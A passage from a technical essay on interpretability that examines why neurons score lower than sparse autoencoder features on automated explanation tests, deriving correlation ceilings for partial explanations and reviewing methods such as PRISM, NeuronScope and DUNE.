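| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits show a similar trade-off. At equal reconstruction error, narrow dictionaries learned small fragments, and very wide ones learned features close to complete training images. The dictionary that gave the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. A feature that matches one handwritten 7 is easy to label, but a dictionary of such features reveals little about how digits are built.

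Some splits reflect real distinctions in the network. In Anthropic's small dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has a narrower version for machine-learning text that promotes "dataset" and "classifier". These different outputs suggest that the model treats the contexts differently. Anthropic conjectures that smaller dictionaries summarise a finer set of true features. If so, a larger dictionary describes the same structure in more detail.

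Feature splitting is unlikely to explain the whole gap in scores, because Cunningham and colleagues found equally high scores in dictionaries smaller than the residual stream. But small dictionaries can also contain features that are active on a single token, and these are easy to name for a reason other than splitting.

### Searching for directions that score well

OpenAI's 2023 work included an experiment that optimised the simulation score directly. The method searched for directions in a layer (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easy to explain, instead of explaining the existing neurons. Bills and colleagues credit the idea and its implementation to Leo Gao.

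According to Atkinson and Feucht, the search starts from a random direction, which is a combination of neurons. The method explains this direction and simulates its activations, as it would for a single neuron. It then keeps the simulated activations fixed, adjusts the direction so that its real activations correlate better with them, writes a new explanation, and repeats.

In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The directions' average was higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

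The size of the increase supports the format argument. A change of coordinates after the nonlinearity doesn't have to change what a network computes, because the next set of weights can undo it exactly. Units in the new coordinates can score much higher even though the layer contains the same information and produces the same output, so the increase can't be evidence that the layer itself became simpler.

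Superposition offers a more favourable interpretation, because it predicts that some directions are much easier to explain than the neurons. But the search would also find any describable pattern that a weighted combination of neurons tracks, whether or not the network uses it. The steps that Atkinson and Feucht describe reward only the score and don't require the directions to cover the layer or to be active one at a time.

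SAE training never uses an explanation, so an SAE's scores are less circular, and better evidence of structure in the activations, than scores from a search that optimises for high scores. But since both methods can produce high scores, a high average alone can't establish that the units are the network's natural parts.

### Whether describability is what matters

The main reply to the format argument is that being easy to describe is a large part of what interpretability means. Anthropic's first criterion for a good decomposition is that people can describe when each feature is active in a way that makes sense across diverse text. Such descriptions help people monitor a model for a topic, for example, or change one aspect of its behaviour. Someone monitoring for tax law can use a unit that is active only for tax law, but a neuron for "chess or tax law" will raise false alarms about chess,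 however accurate its description is.

The blinded human ratings support this reply. The annotator usually could not form any hypothesis about a neuron. If most neurons had two or three clear meanings, the annotator should often have noticed at least one. So, at least for that annotator, the typical neuron was hard to interpret for reasons beyond needing a slightly longer description.

The word "only" in the sceptical view is therefore too strong. Features that people can read one at a time are a real improvement, even if describing them all takes the same total number of sentences. But describability is only one of Anthropic's criteria. Simulation scores don't measure the other two, which are that a feature's effects on later layers should match its description and that the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does.

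The two sides still disagree about whether better descriptions of individual features improve our understanding of the whole layer. A fair test would describe the neurons and the features in the same total number of sentences, replace all their activations with ones simulated from those sentences, and compare how well the model still predicts text. Anthropic considered this replacement for features but estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

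## The view that neurons score low because each gets one explanation

A neuron can be easy to understand and still get a low score. One neuron described by Anthropic responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who knows all four can predict fairly well when it will be active. But if the explainer writes only "Korean text", the simulator predicts no activity on the other three, and the correlation falls even though the explanation is correct but incomplete. A feature that is active only on Korean text avoids this penalty because the same explanation covers all of its activity.

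People who hold this view agree that neurons are polysemantic, but they deny that a low score means a neuron is hard to understand. They blame much of the gap between neuron and feature scores on the limit of one explanation per unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) rejects the assumption that each neuron encodes a single concept and introduces PRISM, a method for writing several descriptions of each unit. Its main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had labelled this neuron "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

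PRISM always sorts a unit's strongest excerpts into five groups and describes each group, so having several descriptions doesn't in itself show that a unit has several meanings. The less the descriptions have in common, the stronger the evidence of several meanings. But even very different descriptions aren't conclusive, because PRISM groups excerpts by their overall content, and two groups could differ in topic although the same kind of word activates the unit in both.

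### The ceiling on a partial explanation

The definition of the score determines how much the score falls when an explanation leaves out meanings. The formulas below for the maximum score are original calculations based on that definition, not published results.

Suppose a unit has $K$ meanings that never occur on the same token. Meaning $k$ occurs on a fraction $p_k$ of tokens and always produces the activation $m_k$. The unit is at zero on all other tokens. The explanation names only meaning 1, and the simulator applies it perfectly, predicting 1 on that meaning's tokens and 0 everywhere else. With $\bar a = \sum_k p_k m_k$ for the unit's mean activation, the correlation is

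$$r = \frac{p_1 (m_1 - \bar a)}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\;\sqrt{\sum_k p_k m_k^2 - \bar a^2}}$$

If every meaning is rare, $p_1$ and $\bar a$ are small enough to ignore next to the other terms, which leaves

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1 m_1^2}{\sum_k p_k m_k^2}}$$

The square of the ceiling is therefore the named meaning's share of the unit's total squared activation. We can check this with the neuron for chess and tax law. Its activation is 1 for chess and 0.71 for tax law, and the squares are 1 and about 0.5. Chess therefore has two thirds of the total, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.82. The exact score was 0.81 because the two topics were rare in that text, but not vanishingly rare.

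When all $K$ meanings are equally frequent and equally strong, an explanation that names one of them can score at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two meanings, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. An explanation that names $j$ of them can score up to $\sqrt{j/K}$. For a neuron with four meanings, the ceiling is 0.50 if the explanation names one, 0.71 if it names two, 0.87 if it names three and 1 if it names all four.

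One short explanation can list several meanings. For example, a simulator could use "academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text". So the limit of one explanation lowers the score of a neuron with a few clear meanings only if the explainer fails to list them.

The explainer may fail because its excerpts don't show all of a neuron's meanings. In the original protocol, it gets five excerpts. If a neuron has four equally strong meanings and each excerpt is equally likely to show any of them, five excerpts cover all four only 23% of the time, and about three on average. If one meaning is much stronger than the others, all five excerpts will probably show that one.

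### Units that are active often

The formula above is too generous to dense units. With $K$ equal meanings, each on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the exact ceiling for naming one of them is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1-Kp}{K(1-p)}}$$

If a unit has four meanings that each occur on 10% of tokens, its score is 0.41 instead of 0.50. The unit is active on 40% of tokens, but the simulator predicts activity on only 10%.

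*Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* shows that the correlation between two on-off variables has an upper bound set by how often each one is on. The dense ceiling is that bound for a prediction that is on at rate $p$ and a unit that is on at rate $Kp$. The bound reaches 1 only when the two rates match, so a complete list of meanings can still score 1 however dense the unit is. But a partial list has a lower ceiling than it would for a rare unit. An explanation that names three of these four meanings can score at most 0.80, compared with 0.87 in the rare case.

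### Different errors with the same score

The ceiling shows that having several meanings can produce a low score. Other faults also produce low scores, so a low score alone doesn't establish that a neuron has several meanings.

Suppose that both the unit and the simulator's predictions are simply on or off. *Precision* is the share of predicted activity that is real, and *recall* is the share of real activity that the simulator predicts. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that as the cases where both variables are off come to dominate, their Pearson correlation approaches

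$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Ecologists had already noted this limit when measuring how often two species occur together, because sites with neither species should not affect the comparison. For a unit that rarely activates, almost every token is like one of those sites, with neither real nor simulated activation.

Here are three units with explanations, each scored on 100,000 tokens:

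| Unit and explanation | Tokens active | Tokens predicted | Tokens in both | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with four meanings, one named exactly | 400 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Feature with one meaning, described too broadly | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Feature with one meaning, described slightly wrongly | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

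Only the neuron is polysemantic, but it gets exactly the same score as the broadly described feature because swapping the true and predicted activations doesn't change a correlation. More text or a more careful measurement would not make the scores differ.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests both errors numerically, using idealised neurons that match a concept exactly. One version of the test drops half of the correct labels, which halves recall, and the other adds wrong labels until precision halves. For rare concepts, the correlation score fell by about 0.147 in both versions. That is close to what the identity predicts if the paper rescales correlations to run from 0 to 1, since a fall from 1 to 0.71 then becomes a fall of 0.146. On the most balanced data, missing labels lowered the score by 0.21 and extra labels by 0.48, so the two errors are interchangeable only for sparse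 units.

Switching to rank correlation doesn't help. In the same test, either error changed the Spearman correlation by less than 0.01 once concepts were rare. Anthropic used Spearman correlation in its one-layer study, though on text with far more activity than these idealised neurons had.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites low scores as evidence that neurons seem to be polysemantic by default. It points to GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, which captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Capturing half of the variance means a correlation of 0.71, which is the ceiling for a neuron with two equal meanings when the explanation names one. Widespread polysemanticity could therefore produce such a low count. But a neuron with one meaning also falls short of 0.71 if its explanation covers all its activity but is right less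 than half the time. The post's other example, vision neurons that respond to unrelated things such as poetry and dice, is better evidence because it shows the separate meanings directly.

Overly broad explanations were a problem in the original work. In their list of contributions, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with first noticing it. At least some of the low scores in that dataset may therefore reflect imprecise explanations, regardless of how many meanings the neurons have.

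Allowing only one explanation can make it less precise. If the excerpts that the explainer reads reflect unrelated meanings, the natural answer is a phrase broad enough to cover them all. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that existing methods, by forcing a single description, produce vague generalisations that miss the specific patterns.

The identity implies that an umbrella phrase covering all of a neuron's meanings can score lower than an explanation that names only one. Suppose the phrase covers all four meanings of a neuron, but the neuron is active on only a tenth of the tokens that fit the phrase. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.1, so the score is 0.32, compared with 0.50 for naming a single meaning. Such a phrase scores higher than naming one of $K$ equal meanings only if its precision is above $1/K$.

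### Text that hides weaker meanings

The discussion so far has assumed that the scored text contains each of a neuron's meanings as often as ordinary text does. Using text chosen because it strongly activates the neuron can raise the ceiling on a single explanation's score so much that most of the neuron's meanings no longer affect the score.

A neuron might have ten equally frequent meanings, one with an activation of 10 and nine with an activation of 5. On ordinary text, the strong meaning accounts for 100 parts of squared activation out of 325, so an explanation that names it alone can score at most about 0.55. If the scored text is instead mostly excerpts that activate the neuron strongly, it might contain ten active tokens from the strong meaning and one from a weak meaning. The strong meaning then accounts for 1,000 parts out of 1,025, and the maximum rises to about 0.99, even though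 the explanation still omits nine of the neuron's ten meanings.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports a similar neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Neuron 136 activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals, so methods that describe only the top activations miss the dog-like animals.

Weaker activations also affect the classifier's performance. The paper set each neuron to zero and measured how accuracy and loss changed on every image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total impact, and the top half accounted for 77%. Impact may be distributed differently in language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a neuron's strongest activations show everything it does.

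Selected text also changes the balance between precision and recall. The leniency toward broad explanations that EleutherAI criticised in simulation scoring is a bias toward recall. The identity contains no such bias, so the bias must come from the text. In the earlier example, a unit is active on "stop" only after a negation. If a quarter of all uses of "stop" follow a negation, the explanation "the word 'stop'" scores 0.50 on ordinary text. On a sample with ten active uses and one inactive use, precision rises from a quarter to ten elevenths, and the score rises to 0.95.

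If an explanation is too narrow, including fewer inactive uses in the sample does not raise its score. EleutherAI's example is the explanation "stop" only after "don't", for a unit that also responds to "stop" after "won't". If half of the active uses in the sample follow "won't", recall is one half and the score stays at 0.71.

On selected text, a broad explanation of a one-meaning feature can still score well, but an explanation that omits a neuron's other meanings loses points when those meanings are equally strong, which puts the neuron at a further disadvantage compared with the feature. When the omitted meanings are weak, they don't appear in the selected text, and the neuron benefits. Which effect is larger in real models can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone, because it depends on how unequal a neuron's meanings are and how researchers choose the text.

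### What changes without the assumptions

The formulas assume that a meaning always produces the same activation. But activations vary, and a simulator can't predict their strength from an explanation that only describes when a unit is active. If the standard deviation within each meaning is $c$ times the mean, the maximum score for a rare unit falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. With $c = 1$, a feature with one perfectly named meaning can reach only 0.71, the same as a neuron with two constant-activation meanings when the explanation names only one. A simulator that could also predict the strengths would avoid this reduction.

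Imperfect simulation lowers scores further, but it doesn't necessarily change the ratio between a neuron's score and a feature's. Suppose the simulator finds 80% of the tokens that fit the named meaning, and 80% of its positive predictions are right. A feature with one meaning then scores 0.80, and a neuron with four equal meanings scores 0.40, the same ratio as with perfect simulation. The ratio changes only if one set of explanations is harder to apply than the other.

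One explanation can score higher when a neuron's meanings occur together, because predicting one meaning partly predicts the other. Suppose a neuron has two equal meanings, half of the tokens for each also carry the other, and the activations add. An explanation that names only one meaning can then score up to 0.87, compared with 0.71 without the overlap.

The assumption that a unit is at zero outside its meanings may matter more when comparing neurons with features. An SAE feature is at exactly zero on most tokens, while a neuron may fluctuate a little on unrelated text. For example, a neuron with one meaning might have an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand and fluctuate on all tokens with a standard deviation of 0.3. A perfect explanation of that meaning would score only about 0.73. The fluctuations are small, but over a thousand tokens their squares add up to about 90, compared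 with 100 for the square of the one strong activation. Faint background activity can therefore lower a neuron's score almost as much as a second meaning would.

Counting a neuron's meanings is a matter of judgement. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes neuron 140 in ResNet-50 as mostly monosemantic, although it represents different types of birds at different activation levels. If "birds" counts as one meaning, a single explanation can cover it, and omission doesn't limit the score. If each species counts as a separate meaning, an explanation that names only one omits the others, which limits its score just as it does for the neuron for snow and dogs. The score is the same in both cases. They differ only in whether the meanings are unrelated, which the definition of polysemantic requires but correlation doesn't measure.

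### What a low score can say about polysemanticity

Real neurons score lower than this view can easily explain. The layer 10 neurons that OpenAI compared with its searched directions averaged 0.147. If omitted meanings were the only cause, a neuron with that score would need about 46 equal meanings ($1/0.147^2$). Some of the loss must come from imperfect explanation and simulation. The searched directions averaged 0.718 in the same layer, which allows a rough correction for these errors. If each direction had one meaning and were subject to the same errors, the neurons' average would still correspond to about 24 equal meanings.

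These figures are rough because an average hides large differences between neurons. If typical neurons really have dozens of equal meanings, it is hard to call them understandable, and a list of their meanings would no longer fit in a sentence. If they have only a few, something besides the single explanation must also be lowering their scores, such as vague explanations, variable strengths or background activity. The second possibility seems more likely to me, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

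A high score on ordinary text is more informative. For a rare unit with equally sparse predictions, a score of $r$ means that the tokens the simulator picked out account for at least about $r^2$ of the unit's squared activation, so a score of 0.8 leaves at most about 36% for anything the explanation missed. That limits the combined weight of the missing meanings but not their number, because many weak meanings could share the 36%. A low score doesn't set a corresponding minimum on that weight, and the unit could have one meaning or fifty.

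Reporting precision and recall separately would narrow the possible causes of a low score. Low precision with high recall suggests that the explanation is too broad. High precision with low recall could mean that the explanation correctly describes only part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. It could also mean that the explanation is too narrow for a unit with a single meaning, such as "stop" only after "don't" for a unit that also responds to "stop" after "won't". Telling these two cases apart requires reading the active tokens that the explanation missed. The explanation needs a small correction if they are uses of "stop" after "won't", but the unit is polysemantic if they are HTTP requests and Korean text.

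## Whether neurons catch up when each gets several explanations

If neurons score low because one explanation leaves out most of their meanings, describing more of those meanings should raise the score. According to the ceiling formula, if an explanation names only one of $K$ equally strong, rare meanings, adding the rest can multiply the score by at most $\sqrt{K}$. Several groups have given neurons more than one explanation, but they measure success differently, and only some also scored SAE features.

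### Better descriptions and separate signs

A neuron can also score low because its one description is bad. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce show how much this can matter. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. Their method samples many candidate descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. The simulator, an 8-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned for the job, predicts activations on the 20 held-out excerpts that activate the neuron most and on 5 random ones.

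For one neuron in the last layer, five candidate explanations scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information and official documentation. Each candidate was a single explanation of the same neuron, so the limit of one explanation per neuron did not cause the difference in scores.

Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron. On a subset that they also annotated by hand, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. Both figures are far above the 0.147 that OpenAI found in one layer of GPT-2 XL. But the model, the explainer and the simulator all differ, and four fifths of the scored excerpts come from the neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues chose to describe neurons instead of SAE features, so their results can't show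 whether neurons have caught up with features.

In one sense, each of these neurons gets two explanations. A neuron in this model multiplies two numbers computed from the same input, so its activation can be positive or negative. Choi and colleagues collected the excerpts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative activations, then described each set separately. One neuron, for example, has strongly positive activations on text such as "east coast" and strongly negative ones on text about Portland and Puget Sound.

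Splitting by sign removes a handicap for neurons. If a neuron's positive and negative meanings are equally common and equally strong, a description of the positive one alone can score at most 0.71 on ordinary text. A description that listed both without their signs would score about zero, because a simulator that answers on a scale from 0 to 10 would predict high values for both, and the two halves would cancel in the correlation. SAE features don't have this problem, because ReLU keeps them from going negative. But the split also makes the test easier, since each description is tested on text chosen for its own sign.

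### Several concepts in one prediction

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* takes a stricter approach in image classifiers. It explains a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, for example

$$s(x) = w_1\,P(\text{dog}\mid x) + w_2\,P(\text{pet}\mid x)$$

where $P(\text{dog}\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains a dog. Labelled data can supply these probabilities, and so can SigLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits an image. A regression finds promising concepts for each neuron. A search then adds them one at a time and refits the weights, until the explanation has ten concepts or another one no longer improves the prediction enough.

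The sum is then scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activations on held-out images, which make up a fifth of the dataset and include images that don't activate the neuron. A concept raises the score only if it predicts something that the other concepts miss, and it lowers the score if it predicts activity on images where the neuron is inactive. The simulator is a different SigLIP model from the one used to help find the explanation. If the same model did both, a concept that it represents incorrectly could still score well.

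The paper's other measure replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside the network. On this measure, these explanations scored more than three times as high as existing ones. The extra concepts may account for only part of the difference, because the method also gives each concept its own weight and fits the whole range of activations, while many earlier methods used only the strongest.

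An explanation can also contain more concepts than meanings. One in the paper begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, which most people would call one theme.

### Separate descriptions for separate groups of text

For each unit, PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations and groups them by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most. PRISM checks each of the five resulting descriptions separately.

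The check has a language model write ten new texts that fit a description, whereas simulation has a model use the description to predict the unit's activations on existing text. The description score is the share of comparisons in which one of the new texts activates the unit more than a random text does. This share is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and a useless description should score about 0.5.

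This score doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out meanings. If a neuron responds to Korean text and three other things, the description "Korean text" can still score close to 1. The old single explanations should therefore score well if they are accurate but incomplete. However, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports an average AUC of only 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.73) for OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, so many of those explanations seem to be wrong or vague as well as incomplete.

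PRISM's own descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons have an average AUC of 0.65, which is no real improvement. The best of each neuron's five descriptions averages 0.85, but picking the best of five raises any score. With only ten texts per description, the best of five descriptions unrelated to the neuron would still score about 0.61. Since 0.85 is well above that, at least one description per neuron usually fits. The paper also found that using more groups raised the best score but lowered the average.

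On SAE features the same method did worse:

| Units | Average of five descriptions | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The paper concludes that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than SAE features. Taken at face value, this means neurons more than caught up with SAE features.

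There are two reasons to doubt this. Each row of the table uses a different model, so differences between rows may reflect the model as much as the kind of unit. The AUC formula may also work against sparse units. As printed, it counts a success only when the matching text has a strictly higher activation than the random one, so a tie counts as a failure. Suppose an SAE feature is inactive on all the random texts and active on four of the ten matching ones. The printed formula gives it 0.4, while the usual half credit for ties would give it 0.7. If the code follows the printed formula, sparsity alone could push the score of a good description below 0.5, and an average like Gemma Scope's 0.43 would be expected.

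SAE features have a larger advantage on PRISM's polysemanticity score, which measures how similar a unit's five descriptions are to each other. The Gemma Scope features had the most similar descriptions at every depth examined. In a small study, seven people rated the similarity of the descriptions for eight units, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score. One GPT-2 XL neuron was quite mixed by both measures, with a human rating of 0.40 and a PRISM score of 0.38 on a scale where 1 means fully consistent. A neuron can therefore have many meanings without being hard to describe.

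NeuronScope splits the explanation instead of the text. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron and breaks them into single conditions. The method groups similar conditions, picks one from each group and rewrites it over up to five rounds. Each round produces eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. The tests cover Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, with four layers from each and the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer.

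The neurons averaged between 2.2 and 5.5 explanations, depending on the layer, and the explanations scored between 0.39 and 0.66. Rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of those scores. But *NeuronScope* measures this improvement against its own explanations before rewriting, which are just as numerous. It compares its explanations with those of a single-description method only by printing them side by side, and it includes no SAE features. The gain is evidence that feedback improves explanations, as sampling 25 candidates does, but not that several explanations predict a neuron better than one.

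Some of the explanations also overlap. A neuron in layer 5 of Llama gets three: the token "Rolla", names of towns linked to notable institutions, and names of populated places. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these are narrower and wider versions of one meaning.

### Why a description's own group is an easy test

The main objection to these methods is that a description can score much higher on text from its own group than on text in general. Suppose a neuron has four equally strong meanings and four descriptions, one for each. On ordinary text, each description can score at most 0.50. On text that contains only its own meaning and some inactive passages, each can score 1. The average doubles even though the neuron and the descriptions haven't changed.

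That increase would be legitimate if the four sentences together also predicted the neuron well, as perfect sentences do. But testing each sentence only on its own group can hide the fact that it is too broad. Suppose each sentence correctly covers its own 100 active tokens but also fits 300 tokens outside its group on which the neuron is inactive. Each sentence still scores 1 on its own group. On all the text together, the four sentences predict activity on 1,600 tokens, of which only 400 are active. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so the joint score is 0.50.

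Adding groups also keeps making the test easier. With as many groups as excerpts, each description could quote its excerpt and pass, but the total description length would be enormous.

*NeuronScope* does not make clear which text it used to score the explanations. One of its formulas scores each explanation on the text of its own component, and another uses held-out text in general. If a neuron has $K$ separate, rare meanings and a sentence explaining each, the average of the sentences' highest possible scores on ordinary text is at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, even if the meanings differ in strength. In layers 5 and 20 of Llama, the neurons average 5.05 and 4.70 explanations, which would put that limit at about 0.44 and 0.46. The reported scores are higher, at 0.51 and 0.52, although real simulations should score well below the limit. The comparison is rough because the number of explanations varies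 between neurons, but it suggests that the explanations either were scored on selected text or overlapped in meaning, as the three about towns do.

### Splitting the neuron into subunits

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid part of this problem by dividing a neuron into subunits. Each subunit has its own activation on every token, so it can be explained and scored like an SAE feature.

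The method first collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. For each input, it records how much each unit in the preceding layer contributed, which is the unit's activation times its weight to the neuron. It then groups inputs with similar patterns of contributions and splits the neuron into subunits, one per group, by dividing up its incoming weights. If one or a few groups rely on a weight clearly more than the others do, their subunits receive it. Otherwise, all the subunits receive equal shares.

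For example, a neuron might have a weight of 2 from a unit for snow, 1 from a unit for dogs and 1 from a unit for outdoor scenes, which occur with both. The snow subunit gets the snow weight and half of the outdoor weight, and the dog subunit gets the dog weight and the other half. On a snowy outdoor scene without dogs, where the snow and outdoor units are both at 1, the subunits have activations of 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the neuron's original value of 3.

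This exact sum is DUNE's main advantage over SAEs, which always lose some of the layer's activity. The example also shows a weakness, since the dog subunit has nonzero activity on a picture without dogs. DUNE's subunits are dense, and some of their activity is negative. But the groups depend on what drives the neuron, so DUNE is less likely than PRISM to separate two topics that share the same activating word.

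Three units in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small open language model, show what one description can hide:

| Unit | Single explanation | Detection score | Subunits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | Software development and troubleshooting | 0.64 | 24 |
| 331 | Chemical processes and production | 0.79 | 19 |
| 543 | Mathematical limits and infinity | 0.93 | 24 |

Unit 543 has a high score, the best of the three, but it clearly has several unrelated meanings. Its activating passages include one about a restaurant called Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles and another about the federal no-fly list. Bağcı and colleagues' descriptions of six of its subunits cover wails and other sounds of distress, sports statistics, measurements, class definitions in program code, copyright notices and mathematical notation.

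These scores come from SAEBench's version of detection, not from simulation. They match 9, 11 and 13 correct answers out of 14, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.93 is only two passages. The test includes so little of a unit's weaker activity that an explanation of the strongest meaning can score very well.

Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the grouping until the layer had about 25 subunits per unit, to match the size of the SAEs they were comparing with. Counts of 19 and 24 are close to the average for that setting, and a different setting would have produced different counts. The number of subunits therefore doesn't measure how many meanings a unit has. Unit 543 has 24 subunits, but the evidence that it has several meanings comes from the six descriptions.

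### Subunits against SAE features

Because the sizes match, neurons and SAE features in the same layer get roughly the same number of sentences in DUNE's comparison. For the language models, Llama 3.1 8B predicted activations from each explanation. For the vision models, Bağcı and colleagues adapted the test from *Linear Explanations*, using one concept per unit and held-out images not selected for strong activation. The last two columns test the ceiling argument by comparing the gain from splitting with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the average number of subunits per unit.

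| Model | Whole units | Subunits | Best SAE | Gain from splitting | $\sqrt{K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 13 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, layer 21 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.071 | – | 5.3 |
| DINOv2-B (vision) | 0.105 | 0.341 | 0.330 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-21k ViT-B (vision) | 0.113 | 0.429 | 0.451 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
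| ConvNeXtV2-Base (vision) | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.330 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

In two of the six rows, the subunits score higher than the best SAE. In three more, they close between about 70% and 93% of the gap. In ConvNeXtV2, splitting has almost no effect. So in most of these models, much of the difference between whole units and SAE features disappears once both have similar numbers of sentences.

The pattern of gains fits the ceiling argument less well. If omitted meanings alone explained the gains, and each single explanation had named the strongest meaning, the gain should never exceed $\sqrt{K}$. It clearly exceeds $\sqrt{K}$ in the ImageNet-21k model, slightly exceeds it in two others, and falls far short of it in ConvNeXtV2. Splitting must also change something else, such as how easy each piece is to describe.

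A control by Bağcı and colleagues suggests that the gain doesn't come mainly from having more sentences to fit each unit's behavior. They randomly divided each DINOv2-B unit's weights into eight subunits, each with its own explanation, and the average score rose only from 0.105 to 0.134. With subunits based on the contribution patterns, it reached 0.341. The large gain depends on finding structure that was already in the weights and inputs.

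The control also shows why DUNE doesn't simply vindicate neurons. Its subunits are new units found by decomposing the original ones, so in that respect they resemble SAE features rather than extra explanations of an unchanged neuron. Their high scores support the claim, also made by proponents of SAEs, that the original units mix separable meanings, but count against the idea that only an SAE can separate them.

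The language-model results deserve less weight than the vision results for two reasons. First, the scores are tiny, and even the winning explanations in layer 16 have a correlation of 0.083, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Second, Bağcı and colleagues built only one version of DUNE and one of each SAE they trained for each language-model layer, so a difference of 0.013 could change with another training run.

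The units are also outputs of a linear layer, not neurons in the strict sense. In the language models, they are the coordinates that an MLP writes to the residual stream. Like other residual-stream coordinates, they are probably an easier baseline than the neurons inside the MLP.

Other tests of layer 16 favour SAEs. Detection accuracy rises from 0.62 for whole units to 0.76 for subunits, but the best SAE reaches 0.81. In another test, a judge has to pick the one passage out of five that doesn't activate a unit. Guessing would score 0.20, whole units score 0.203, subunits score 0.208, and SAEs score between 0.24 and 0.29. But if a passage has to reach 25% of the unit's maximum to count as active, the subunits' detection accuracy is 0.855, higher than that of any SAE in the comparison.

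### An equal number of sentences for both

A fair comparison would use as many sentences for a layer's neurons as for its features, and could use both sets to predict the same activations. In Anthropic's one-layer model, each neuron would get eight sentences and each feature one. The simulator would use them to predict activations on new text that nobody had sorted by meaning. A weighted sum would combine each neuron's eight predictions into one, with weights fitted on other text, as in *Linear Explanations*. The SAE's decoder would turn the simulated feature activations into predictions for the same 512 neurons. The score for both sets would be the correlation between the predicted and true neuron activations.

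Such a test would penalize the neurons for false alarms between their sentences, and penalize the SAE for whatever it fails to reconstruct. It would also be easier to interpret than a full replacement of the layer's activations, because we wouldn't have to judge how much it matters when the model's own predictions get worse.

Among the experiments described here, DUNE comes closest to testing this. It matches the number of units and includes SAE features from the same layer, but it scores each subunit only against that subunit's own activation, so the scores don't test whether the explanations jointly predict the original unit. A joint prediction would be simple to add. Because the subunits sum exactly to the unit, it would be the sum of their simulated activations, suitably scaled.

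The score of that prediction depends on how the subunits relate to each other. If they vary independently, with equal variance and equally good explanations, the joint score equals the subunits' own score. In layer 16 of Gemma, the comparison would then be 0.083 with about 25 sentences against 0.015 with one. But the joint score can be much lower if two subunits each combine a part that is easy to describe with an equally large part that nobody can describe, and the describable parts are equal in size and opposite in sign. Each subunit can score 0.71, but the describable parts cancel in the sum, so the two sentences predict nothing about the unit. DUNE's subunits are partly negative, so some cancellation is possible, though their separate scores don't measure how much occurs.

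Equal numbers of sentences wouldn't mean equal amounts of information either. DUNE splits each unit independently, and Bağcı and colleagues note that subunits of different units may represent the same concept, so the roughly 16,000 sentences for layer 16 may include many near-copies. An SAE, by contrast, can use one feature for a concept that many neurons share. A joint test should report both how many distinct sentences each side uses and how well they predict.

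## Whether sparsity and the choice of scored text produce the gap

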